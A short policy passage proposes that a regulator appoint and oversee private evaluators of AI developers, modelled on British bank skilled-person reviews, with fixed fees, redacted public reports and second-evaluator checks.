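Placing private evaluators under a regulator's authority would combine some of these strengths. The regulator would appoint the evaluator and guarantee its access, as British regulators can when they appoint a skilled person to examine a bank. The developer would pay a fixed fee. It could still remove trade secrets from the public version of the report, but the regulator would read the full text and could ask a second evaluator whether the evidence supported the conclusions.
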